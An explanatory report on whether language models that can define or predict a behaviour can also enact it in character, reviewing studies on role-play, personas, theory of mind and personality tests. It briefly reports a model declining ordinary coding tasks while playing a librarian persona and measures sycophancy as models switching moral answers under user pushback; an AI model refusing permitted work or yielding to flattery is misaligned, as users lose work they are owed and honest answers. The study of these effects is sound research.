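# Whether language models that can describe a behaviour can also reliably produce it in character

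## Knowing about a behaviour and acting it out

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a passage one word or word fragment at a time. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People also use the models to write as a particular person, such as a game character, a patient for a trainee doctor to interview, or a respondent in a simulated survey. To do this, a model needs correct information about how such a person behaves and has to turn it into words the person might plausibly have said.

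A current chat model can explain that someone making a grudging apology says sorry because they have to, concedes as little as possible, and shows resentment through an "if", a clipped sentence or a dig at the recipient. A user might then ask the same model to write one in the voice of a warehouse foreman whose boss has ordered him to apologise to a colleague. A good attempt might be: "Sorry the pallets were in your way. Next time I'll ask before I do my job." In a poor attempt, the foreman might own his mistake, acknowledge how it made his colleague feel and promise to communicate better. Or he might announce that he resents apologising, which describes the resentment instead of showing it in the way he apologises. Neither failure would show that the model can't describe a grudging apology.

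### Four abilities

Four abilities are easy to confuse: defining, recognising, predicting and enacting a behaviour. Defining a grudging apology means saying what one is, and recognising it means picking it out from among sincere apologies. Predicting means saying what a foreman who has apologised grudgingly will do when his colleague warmly answers that it's all forgotten. Enacting means writing the foreman's own words, or making his choices, so that the resentment shows in them. This report uses "describing" for the first three, because each produces a correct statement about the behaviour, whereas enacting produces the behaviour itself. "The gap" refers to the difference between how well a model describes a behaviour and how well it enacts it.

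Predicting what someone will do falls between knowing about a behaviour and acting it out. Researchers on theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people believe or want, often classify prediction as applying knowledge. *SimpleToM* (2024), a test designed to expose a gap between having knowledge and applying it, uses short stories with questions about whether a person is likely to be aware of some key fact, what that person will do next, and whether the action was reasonable. It classifies only the awareness question as testing explicit knowledge of a mental state. The other two count as applied, because a model has to work out the mental state unprompted and then use it. Still, a prediction about the foreman is written in the third person, and a model can get it right without writing a line he would say.

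A model can also fail to enact a character because something went wrong at an earlier stage. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) splits faithful role-play into anchoring (retaining the facts about the character), recalling (retrieving the right ones when the dialogue needs them), bounding (staying within what the character knows) and enacting in a narrow sense (writing a natural reply from what the model has recalled). Performance at the earlier stages affected performance at the later ones. An apology may therefore sound false because the model lost a fact about the foreman rather than because it has trouble expressing resentment, and scoring only the finished reply cannot reveal which of these happened.

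### Knowing that and knowing how

In the 1940s, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic account of the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes his argument that telling a stupid player any set of truths would not make him a clever one. Similarly, a person can watch a swimmer and learn that this is a way to swim, but still be unable to swim. Philosophers whom Ryle called intellectualists reply that know-how is knowledge of facts, held in a practical form that the onlooker lacks. Their critics find that practical form obscure.

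*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. When models tuned a compiler (the software that turns source code into machine instructions), their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. When they tuned the settings of a machine-learning system, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. The explanations read equally well in both cases. The evidence covers only two technical tasks, but it is enough to show that a model's fluent explanation of a task is poor evidence that it can do the task.

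Language models differ from people in ways that limit the comparison. A swimmer describes swimming with the voice and swims with the body, so one ability can exist without the other. A language model produces only text, and the same network writes both the definition of a behaviour and the dialogue that acts it out, so a lack of physical skill can't explain the failure. People also tend to learn explanations alongside practice, so a mechanic's good explanation is some evidence of skill, whereas a model has learned its explanations from what other people wrote. And Ryle's player is one person with one set of skills, while a model writes many characters and may do one well and another badly. The human case is also more complicated than these contrasts suggest. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites clinical work on people who correctly identify what others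 believe but fail to use it to predict what they will do.

### The model and the character it writes

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, they train a network to predict what comes next in books, articles, code and forum threads. The result, a base model, can continue almost any kind of document. In post-training, they give the base model dialogues between a user and an AI assistant and adjust it until the assistant's replies are helpful and accurate. The Assistant is the character whose lines the model learns to write in these dialogues.

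The model is the network, and a character (or persona) is the figure whose words the model is writing. The foreman and the Assistant are both characters, and they differ mainly in how much the model has been trained to produce them. When the foreman apologises too graciously, the model may be carrying over the Assistant's manners.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) is the best-known statement of this view. A base model repeatedly predicts which word is likely to come next in text of the kind it learned from. If the text so far introduces a helpful assistant, the likely continuation is what a helpful assistant would say, so the model in effect plays that part. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a script. They give the example of a chatbot playing twenty questions. When told to think of an object,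 it gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without ever settling on an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. On this account, the model likewise maintains a range of characters compatible with the text so far, and each new line narrows that range. They call this "role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no true voice beneath the characters.

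The foreman's resentment therefore exists only in the words that imply it. Once he says something gracious, the model generates the rest of his lines from text that suggests he is a gracious man. Shanahan and colleagues note that the guessing game is easily fixed by letting the system record its object in a hidden monologue. A model that reasons before it replies could settle a character's attitude in the same way. Shanahan and colleagues also limit the account to base models and warn that post-training may start to blur the distinction between the simulator and the characters it simulates.

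In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) claim that a model learns during pre-training to simulate many different characters, drawing on the real people, fictional figures and AI systems in its training text. They also claim that post-training brings out and refines one character, the Assistant, so that a person using a chatbot is mainly dealing with the Assistant. If that is right, the Assistant's traits predict much of what the chatbot will do, though Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

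Not everyone accepts that the Assistant is one role among others. The essay *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* discusses an exchange in which the philosopher David Chalmers held that Claude "realizes" the Assistant and does not play it. Lindsey asked whether the same model, writing John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript, then realizes Kennedy. The essay answers that the two cases differ because the model's circumstances fit only the Assistant. A model writing as the Assistant meets users, files and code that runs, as an AI would expect. A model writing as Kennedy cannot sign a cheque and is fluent in every major programming language, neither of which fits Kennedy. The dispute is unsettled, but on either view the foreman has less support than the Assistant, which training built up and everyday use keeps confirming.

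### Why the abilities might go together, and why they might not

The persona selection model gives a reason to expect little or no gap between describing a behaviour and producing it. To predict a character's words well, a model has to represent what the character wants and believes. Marks and colleagues give an example in which a base model continues a story about Linda, who has asked an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he has secretly been after for months. The model had David give her a lukewarm reference, which makes sense only if it somehow took his ambition into account. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training on descriptions alone produced the behaviour. Researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When told to reply as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although it had seen no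 example of Pangolin doing so.

These cases are limited evidence that a model can act out a behaviour it can describe. The continuation about David is a good prediction, but it only describes the reference as lukewarm, which doesn't show that the model can write a grudging letter of recommendation. One short instruction completely specifies answering in German, which isn't true of acting resentful.

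One reason to expect a gap is that training text about a kind of person differs from text by that kind of person. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, point out that writers seldom label their own words with their identity, so text that names a group may well come from an outsider. They had four models answer questions as members of 16 demographic groups and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people, some speaking for their own group and some imitating another. On a question about what life in the group is like, the models' answers as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. Asked about immigration, a model answering as a person with impaired vision mentioned not being able to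 see the crowds at the border. Prompting with a typical name instead of a racial label moved some of the answers closer to what members of the group wrote. The models date from 2023 and newer ones may do better, but the point about labels also applies to behaviours, since people who write the phrase "grudging apology" are usually complaining about someone else's apology.

Another reason is that post-training favours a single character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, recorded the internal activity for each role, and looked for the main way in which the roles differed. In all three models, it was roughly how close a role was to the Assistant. When they repeated the exercise with traits, calm and conscientious were at the Assistant's end of the range. The foreman needs to be bitter, petty and sarcastic. Bitter was at the opposite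 end, and petty and sarcastic were among the traits least like the Assistant in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues then pushed the models' activity a little way from the Assistant's end while they played roles such as lawyer or researcher. Unmodified models tended to take these roles while still introducing themselves as an AI. The push made them more likely to take on the role completely, and a harder push produced a mystical, theatrical style. Because the push added no knowledge about the roles, its effect is good evidence that something besides information limits enactment. It also suggests that the limit is soft, and Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. One of the models was also available in its base form, where the main dimensions of character were nearly identical, so the material for other characters seems to be there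 from pre-training on.

### What "reliably" asks for

One good apology from the foreman proves that a model can write one. The model does so reliably only if the behaviour holds across different situations, prompt wordings and turns of a conversation.

A trait should appear in the situations that call for it, not only when someone asks about it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. They interviewed each character at intervals about its knowledge, relationships and traits, and the average score on each was between 87 and 96 out of 100. They also took 3,846 consequential choices and tested what the model did when the prompt kept the facts of the situation but left out the personality. In about three-quarters of these choices, the model's default was already something the character would accept. The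 persona changed how forcefully the character acted in fewer than one in five, and in about one in six the default was less forceful than the character would have been. A character's interview score did not predict how much its persona changed its choices. High fidelity may therefore simply mean that the character and the Assistant happened to agree, so a fair test needs situations in which they would act differently.

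A prompt can describe the same person in many ways, and the choice of wording can change the results. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared three phrasings of one persona prompt, all containing the same information. For one model, DeepSeek V3.2, the phrasing changed the simulation's score by 1.3 percentage points on one study and 13.3 on another. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) found a smaller influence from wording when it rephrased the instruction to answer as a native speaker of a language. The main effects kept their direction, but their size and statistical significance changed.

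Whether a prompt describes what a character is or what it does makes a larger difference. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) described eight customer personas once with adjectives, motives and sample phrases, and once with target rates for features of speech such as hedging, politeness and filler words. A statistical test of writing style could barely tell the personas apart with the adjective-based prompts, but did moderately well with the rate-based ones for most models. The rate-based prompts also included rules against the model's usual Assistant habits, which may explain part of the improvement, and personas that kept to their rates did not always sound natural. Stronger models were not consistently easier to steer, and two recent Gemini models hardly responded to the change in prompts.

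A model given only a description of a persona has to work out what such a person would do, and models differ in whether they act on it at all. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a study of coding assistants, gave two models the persona of a research librarian with no instructions about how to behave. Anthropic's Opus sometimes declined programming tasks in character and offered to find some books. This made it better at playing the librarian, but its score for correct code fell from 0.92 to 0.67. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never declined in character.

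Staying in character over many turns is the hardest demand to check in a short test. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play characters such as Michael Scott and HAL 9000 for more than 100 rounds of dialogue. The models' knowledge of the character, their style and their adherence to the role all declined, and did so faster when the user wanted tasks done than when the conversation was about the character. Their replies became more like those of the same model with no persona. The conversations fitted well within each model's context window, so the persona description was still part of the input.

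A model can stop speaking as a character even when it still has the full conversation history. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software had kept the conversation history but supplied the persona's instructions only on the first turn of each session. In a reconstruction, agents that received the instructions on every turn showed none of the faults in 20 sessions, while 37 of 40 failed when they received them only once and then went through some automated check-ins. A rich conversation with a person could sustain the persona for a while without the instructions. After the user corrected them, 13 of the 37 failed agents went back to chatting normally. In a separate follow-up experiment, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had recovered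 in this way whom he was talking to, and none answered as Paul under the scoring rules fixed in advance.

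## How researchers test describing and producing separately

If the resentful foreman's apology comes out gracious, the model may be able to describe a grudging apology but not write one, or it may be unable to describe one at all. To separate these explanations, researchers first test whether a model can define a concept, then whether it can use it. They count failures only on concepts the model defined correctly. A model that correctly defines ten concepts and misuses four of them has a failure rate of 40%, regardless of how it handles the concepts it couldn't define.

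### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) applied this design to 32 concepts in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They first explain why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a good exam rules those ways out. For example, a student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

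Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function that takes any relevant piece of text, such as a definition or a poem, and returns 1 if the text is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is called c. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation matching c on all of them matches c everywhere. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it matches c on the whole keystone but differs from c elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. An exam designed for people is also valid for models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do, and a single case of potemkin understanding shows that this condition doesn't hold.

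In the experiment, the keystone was a correct definition. Seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it). Mancoridis and colleagues graded the definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them. The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks:

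- Classifying meant saying whether an example was a true instance of the concept. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists.
- Generating meant producing an instance under extra constraints. A model might have to illustrate a literary technique in a passage about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity", or illustrate two biases while avoiding a third.
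- Editing meant changing an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for instance by adding a line of dialogue to a Reddit post.

Where the definition was correct, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure is double the raw error rate of 27.5%. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is no better than guessing. The other two rates needed no correction, since random guessing wouldn't produce a sonnet, and 0.40 means that 40% of attempts failed. Raw error rates were higher for producing an example than for recognising one, but the correction reverses the order.

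The highest of the three rates is for classifying, which counts as describing, so it measures a gap between defining a concept and recognising it. Generating is the closest task to enacting, and its results differed sharply by subject. In game theory, failure rates ran from 22% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL. Some of the game theory prompts asked for a three-by-three payoff table in which every number was different and an exact number of outcomes met a condition, so a model that understood the concept could still fail because of an arithmetic mistake.

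Of the subjects tested, psychological biases come closest to writing a character. Models failed to produce an example of a bias 0 to 27% of the time, depending on the model. Each model wrote at most 11 of these examples, so one failure moves its rate by about nine points. The same models were worse at recognising biases, with raw error rates of 31 to 41% when they judged whether a Reddit post showed one. One likely reason is that a model can pick a textbook case when it writes its own example, whereas a real post is often ambiguous.

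Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent with themselves. Nine models wrote true and false examples of each concept, then judged in a separate query whether each example was a true one. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall. GPT-4o did so about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before it answers), less than 2%. But o3-mini was less consistent on another test, in which models wrote their own exam questions, produced right and subtly wrong answers, and then graded them. About a third of its grades didn't match the kind of answer it had tried to write.

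A forum essay, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, that the study didn't measure how often people fail, and that doubling inflates the failure rates. The last objection is weak, because doubling corrects for guessing, which is a reasonable way to put the tasks on one scale. The essay also halves all three rates to undo the correction, although only the classifying rate included it, so it gives the generating and editing failure rates as 20% when they were 40%.

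The objection about memorising is stronger. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated it by also requiring a model to classify several examples correctly before they credited it with the concept, and performance on ten further examples improved only modestly. Their answer to the objection about the human failure rate is weaker. They show mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but these are a few chosen examples rather than a measured comparison with people. This weakens the claim that the failures are unlike human ones, but not the finding that a correct definition was a poor guide to what these models could do with a concept.

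All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their failure rates are poor estimates for current models. Models still have difficulty applying knowledge in newer tests. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language test, has sets of questions that require the same knowledge, but applying it takes more work at each level. Among three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge made up 37.3% of all failures at the lowest level and 76.9% at the highest. *KLEAR* also tested models with the necessary knowledge in the prompt, which leaves less doubt about whether they had it. Seven of the eight models then scored at least 83.3% at the middle level. At the highest level, scores ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%, and adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised them by 2.9 to 15.3 points.

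### Stories about people

A character's behaviour depends on what the character believes, and asking a model to define a poem or a game doesn't test whether it can infer those beliefs. In one story from *SimpleToM*, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy. The model has to answer whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable. A model that infers that Mary can't see into the can should predict that she will pay and answer that paying was reasonable. The dataset has 1,147 stories, and three annotators approved every part of each one. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to work out who knows what from the situation.

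*SimpleToM* tested 21 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them. Guessing would score 50 on every question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

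A score of 15.3 on a two-way question is far worse than guessing, so GPT-4o was repeatedly making the same mistake, judging characters as if they knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. When told to think step by step, it reasoned that the neighbour would put safety first because the toolbox contained a snake. On a sample of 50 stories, people's accuracy was fairly steady across all three kinds of question.

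Hints in the prompt raised models' scores, but by very different amounts. *SimpleToM* added a model's own answer about what a person was aware of to the prompt before asking the next question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score then rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging it, while Llama 3.1 405B's score for judging rose only from 10.0% to 25.8%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score for predicting behaviour from 49.5% to 62.8%, while telling it to think about what each person was aware of raised it to 87.4%.

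What a model reasons about therefore matters more than how much it reasons. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, predicted behaviour less accurately than the older o1-preview. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models did not consistently beat other models on theory-of-mind tasks. Their reasoning failed more often when it was longer, and limiting its length improved the results.

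*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, from October 2026, turns this difference into a measure:

explicit-to-applied gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

On the *SimpleToM* stories, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on the awareness question, the only one counted as explicit, and 27.5% on the applied questions. Its average over all the questions was 51.5%, which hides the large difference between the two scores.

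The size of the gap also depends on how the test is run. *SimpleToM* reported scores for Llama 3.1 8B of 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement, a gap of about 42 points between awareness and the average of the other two. The October study compared the probabilities the model gave to each option instead of using its written answer, which may account for some of the difference between the two studies' gaps.

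A model may show this gap because it can't do the reasoning that connects a belief to an action, or because it can but usually doesn't. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tried to separate these explanations by giving models help. Reminding Llama of its own answer about awareness raised its score for predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, which favours the second explanation. Showing it an answered question from a similar story raised the behaviour score about as much but lowered its score for judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%, so help that improves one use of the knowledge can worsen another.

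Help made much less difference on DynToM, a test of how people's mental states change over five scenes. Even with a table of the correct mental states in the prompt, the three models, all small and open, scored 42.2%, 22.0% and 14.5%, where guessing would score about 14%. Every question was multiple choice, and according to the study, the gap may look different when a model has to write its own answer.

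### Right principle, wrong execution

Researchers can also test for both abilities in a single answer. Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, used a classic economics problem in which two cafés choose where to open and what to charge, and each tourist goes to the one with the lower combined cost of price and walking. Three of the eight questions required a model to reason backwards from an outcome, for example to infer a rival's costs from its prices. For these, GPT-5.2 judged separately whether an answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly.

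GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in eight of its 27 answers (29.6%) and carried it out in none. Singh also tried four prompts designed to change how the models reasoned. Counting answers with and without these prompts, GPT-4.1-mini carried out the strategy correctly in one of 135.

GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, did better, with 37.0% for the principle and 18.5% for the execution. When prompted to state principles, then make predictions and then decide, it scored 25.9% on both. Singh's conclusion that this fully closed the gap is too generous. The rates met partly because GPT-5-mini identified the right principle less often than before. Singh's table also gives a separate gap figure of 14.8% for this prompt, which fits the other numbers if it counts answers with the right principle but the wrong execution. In that case, there were four such answers out of 27, and another four had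 the wrong principle but the right execution. The two rates can be equal even when some answers get only one part right, so a paired test has to compare the two results answer by answer.

One explanation for failures like GPT-4.1-mini's draws on the psychologist John Anderson's theory that people turn facts into skills by practising them. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), which tests whether models can apply expert investors' methods, uses this theory to argue that training on text teaches a model to describe Warren Buffett's rules but not to apply them in order and reject investments that fail them. The argument is plausible for pre-training but less convincing for models that developers also train by rewarding correct solutions, since that is a kind of practice. *InvestPhilBench* itself proposes training on the steps of a solution as a remedy.

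### How a measured gap can mislead

A small gap is a good result only if both scores are high. The three models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* had gaps between −0.8 and 8.5 points on OpenToM, a test that uses longer stories with several characters, compared with a gap of 71.9 points on the *SimpleToM* stories. But their overall accuracy on OpenToM was only 36 to 43%, so the paper reports both scores alongside the gap.

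A large gap between describing and producing may mean only that the production test was harder. A definition is short and has probably appeared many times in the training text, while a scene is longer and must meet several demands at once. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models a written arithmetic procedure and two numbers to apply it to. Average accuracy fell from 63% for procedures of five steps to 20% for procedures of 95 steps, although the prompt contained everything the models needed. Some models stopped early or gave no answer. A model that writes 30 lines for the foreman and slips in the twentieth may have the same trouble with length, so the slip is weak evidence about how well it understands resentment.

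The judge is another source of error. In Singh's study, one author rescored 180 of the 720 answers and gave the same score as GPT-5.2 to 176 of them. But those questions had expected answers and a detailed rubric, whereas there is no answer key for whether an apology sounds grudging. Singh also acknowledges that a model judge may be biased towards a certain style of response. In the Potemkin study, GPT-4o often disagreed with its own examples, which is a reason not to accept a model's assessment of its own writing without checking it.

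When a judge scores fidelity to a character, the right style can hide behaviour that doesn't fit. If a model playing a gruff foreman swears, grumbles about the forklift and mentions pallets in every line, the judge might score it highly even if the foreman then makes a sincere apology that is out of character. A fidelity score for villains, discussed under selfish and cruel characters, may have the same problem.

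### What a fair test of writing in character needs

None of these experiments tests a model speaking as a particular person. A fair paired test would use the same character, situation and behaviour in both halves. In the describing half, the model would predict what the foreman is likely to say and distinguish his grudging apology from a sincere one and an openly hostile one. In the producing half, it would write his words in a fresh conversation. The describing half should contain several questions, because a model may have memorised a definition. Some runs should also include a correct description of a grudging apology in the prompt, as *KLEAR* did with background knowledge. If the model still writes a gracious apology, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the cause.

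The test also needs a control for difficulty. The same model could write a sincere apology from the same foreman, at the same length and under the same constraints. If the resentful and sincere apologies both turn out badly, the model has trouble with foremen or with the constraints, and the result is not evidence of a specific problem with resentment. Another run should leave out the character to show what the Assistant writes by default, since its default choices often happen to suit the character. For characters who know less than the model, pairs of nearly identical scenes can show how often a guess would succeed. Where possible, the test should cover choices as well as words, since a model's answers to a personality questionnaire can differ from its decisions.

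Judges should see the apology without the description of the foreman. If they have to say whether the speaker sounds sorry, grudging or hostile, the apology gets no credit for merely mentioning pallets. They should also see some deliberately wrong apologies, which would expose a judge who approves everything. Mancoridis and colleagues took a similar precaution when they had models grade their own answers. A model can do most of the judging if researchers first check its verdicts against those of human readers on the same kind of writing.

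People should also write some of the apologies under the same instructions, because many people who know what a grudging apology is would struggle to write a convincing one. The published results should pair the model's description with its written apology for every situation and attempt, so that readers can count how often it described the foreman correctly but wrote him badly.

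## Personality traits in questionnaires and in decisions

Psychologists measure personality with questionnaires and by observing behaviour, so researchers can use existing tests for both halves of a paired experiment. Most use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and unstable moods). They assign a trait with a prompt such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." The model then rates statements about itself from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In a separate conversation with the same prompt, it does a task in which an agreeable person should act differently from other people.

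The questionnaire answers, or self-reports, count as describing even though they are in the first person, while the task tests enacting.

### The Personality Illusion

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested 12 chat models, ranging from the tiny Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They adapted four tasks from psychology:

- For risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, while a bad card lost points and ended the game.
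- For stereotyping, it matched words such as "peace" and "violence" with one of two social groups.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice, which gave one score for overconfidence and another for inconsistency.
- For sycophancy, it answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answered again after a user had argued for the opposite. The score was how often it switched.

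The first experiment tested whether the models' self-reports predicted their behaviour when they had no assigned trait. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists have found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, with 82% of all its links in the human direction.

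Next, Han and colleagues assigned models an agreeable persona. In people, agreeableness tends to go with more sycophancy. They fitted a logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether its prompt contained the persona. The coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the prompt contained the persona by e^3.95, or about 52. For sycophancy, the coefficient was 0.03, which multiplied the odds by only about 1.03. The sycophancy score was therefore almost no help in detecting the persona, even though the questionnaire score was a strong indicator of it.

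The sycophancy coefficient varied with the wording of the persona, from −0.05 to 0.32 across three styles of prompt, and was statistically significant in at least one case. It was still much smaller than the coefficients for self-reported agreeableness, which ranged from 3.6 to 4.4. A second persona, with adjectives such as disciplined and goal-oriented, raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on the card game.

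Both tasks may have left the character little room to affect the answers. In the sycophancy task, the model can only answer yes or no when asked which choice is more ethical, so an agreeable character who kept her view and put it kindly would score the same as a blunt one. In the card game, the model's instructions are to maximise its points, and a disciplined character might respond by working out the best number of cards, much as the Assistant would. The experiment is good evidence that these personas barely changed these decisions, but weaker evidence that the models couldn't play an agreeable or disciplined person.

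### Tasks that researchers first tried on people

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried the tasks in *ActTraitBench* on people before giving them to models. Each of the 11 tasks targets one component of a Big Five trait, such as sociability or trust. In the task for aesthetic sensitivity, a component of openness, a buyer has chosen a plain but good office cup for 99 points and can pay up to 99 more to add a painting, poetry or music. The model names a price and explains it in about 50 words, and GPT-5.4 converts the answer into a trait score from 1 to 5. When four people scored 200 responses, GPT-5.4's score matched their median exactly in 64% of cases and was within one level of it in 98.5%.

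Up to 94 people did each task and filled in the questionnaire. Over three rounds, Yang and colleagues revised the tasks and kept those on which people's decisions correlated with their self-reports. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness, where 1 would mean that people ranked in the same order on both measures.

They then put the judge's scores on the same scale as the questionnaire. If a decision falls in, say, the top tenth of the judge's scores for a task, it receives the average questionnaire score of the top tenth of people. This corrects for a judge that is too harsh or avoids extremes.

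The knowledge-decision gap compares the two sets of scores:

G = (1/M) Σₘ (1/5) Σᵢ (Kᵢₘ − Dᵢₘ)²

Here K is the questionnaire score ("knowledge") and D is the decision score for trait i in run m, and M is the number of runs (three). The formula squares the difference for each trait, averages over the five traits and then averages over the runs. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out and gives large differences extra weight.

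For example, when the Chinese model GLM-5 was assigned no trait, its questionnaire scores were higher than its decision scores by 0.74 for extraversion, 0.94 for agreeableness, 1.21 for conscientiousness and 0.70 for openness, but 2.31 lower for neuroticism. The squares of these differences are 0.55, 0.88, 1.46, 0.49 and 5.34, and their mean is about 1.74. The published gap is slightly larger, at 1.789, because the formula squares the differences in each run before averaging, so variation between runs adds to the total. Neuroticism contributes about 61% of the sum of the squares. GLM-5 rated itself 1.08 for neuroticism, close to the minimum, but its decisions scored 3.39.

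The human baseline is 0.445. GPT-4o (0.283), Qwen3 8B (0.234) and Qwen3 1.7B (0.189) had smaller gaps than people, and the other 11 models ranged from 0.471 to 2.170. Taking square roots gives a typical difference of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale for people and 1.3 for GLM-5.

Yang and colleagues point out that a small gap between questionnaire and decision scores can be meaningless, as with Qwen3 1.7B. Its questionnaire scores were all between 3.00 and 3.17, and three of its five decision scores were within about 0.2 of the midpoint. A model that gave noncommittal answers to everything would have almost no gap and no discernible personality.

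A model with a gap below the human figure of 0.445 is also not necessarily more consistent than a person, because the gaps can have different sources. People's average questionnaire and decision scores differed by at most 0.18 on any trait, and those differences alone would produce a gap of only about 0.01. Nearly all of the human gap must therefore come from individuals whose decisions differed from their self-reports in opposite directions. Most of GLM-5's gap, by contrast, comes from the same differences recurring in every run.

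Some of the largest gaps may partly result from the scoring. Because the conversion averages over a group of people, the highest possible decision score will usually be below 5, but a model can still rate itself 5 on every questionnaire item. GLM-5 rated itself 4.97 for conscientiousness, so it would probably have shown a gap on that trait even if the judge had given its decisions the highest possible rating.

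### Assigning high and low traits

The results so far are for the Assistant, since the prompt assigned no personality. Yang and colleagues also told the models to play characters who were high on a trait (target score 4) or low on it (target score 2). The table gives the average distance from these targets for seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Gap with no assigned trait | Questionnaire, distance from target | Decisions, distance from target |
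|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.189 | 0.941 | 0.918 |
| GPT-4o | 0.283 | 0.477 | 0.494 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.313 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.574 | 0.121 | 0.545 |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 1.541 | 0.264 | 0.319 |
| GLM-5 | 1.789 | 0.161 | 0.406 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.834 | 0.189 | 0.561 |

In 12 of the 14 models, decisions were further from the target than questionnaire answers were. The difference was tiny in some of these models, such as GPT-4o (0.017) and DeepSeek V3 (0.004). It was much larger in DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose questionnaire answers matched the target almost perfectly while its decisions were about half a point off.

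Enactment was weaker than description here, but the same numbers show that the personas did change decisions. A model that ignored its persona would make the same decisions whether it was playing the high character or the low one. Since the targets are two points apart, its average distance from them would be at least 1. Every model's average distance was below 1, although Qwen3 1.7B's was only just below.

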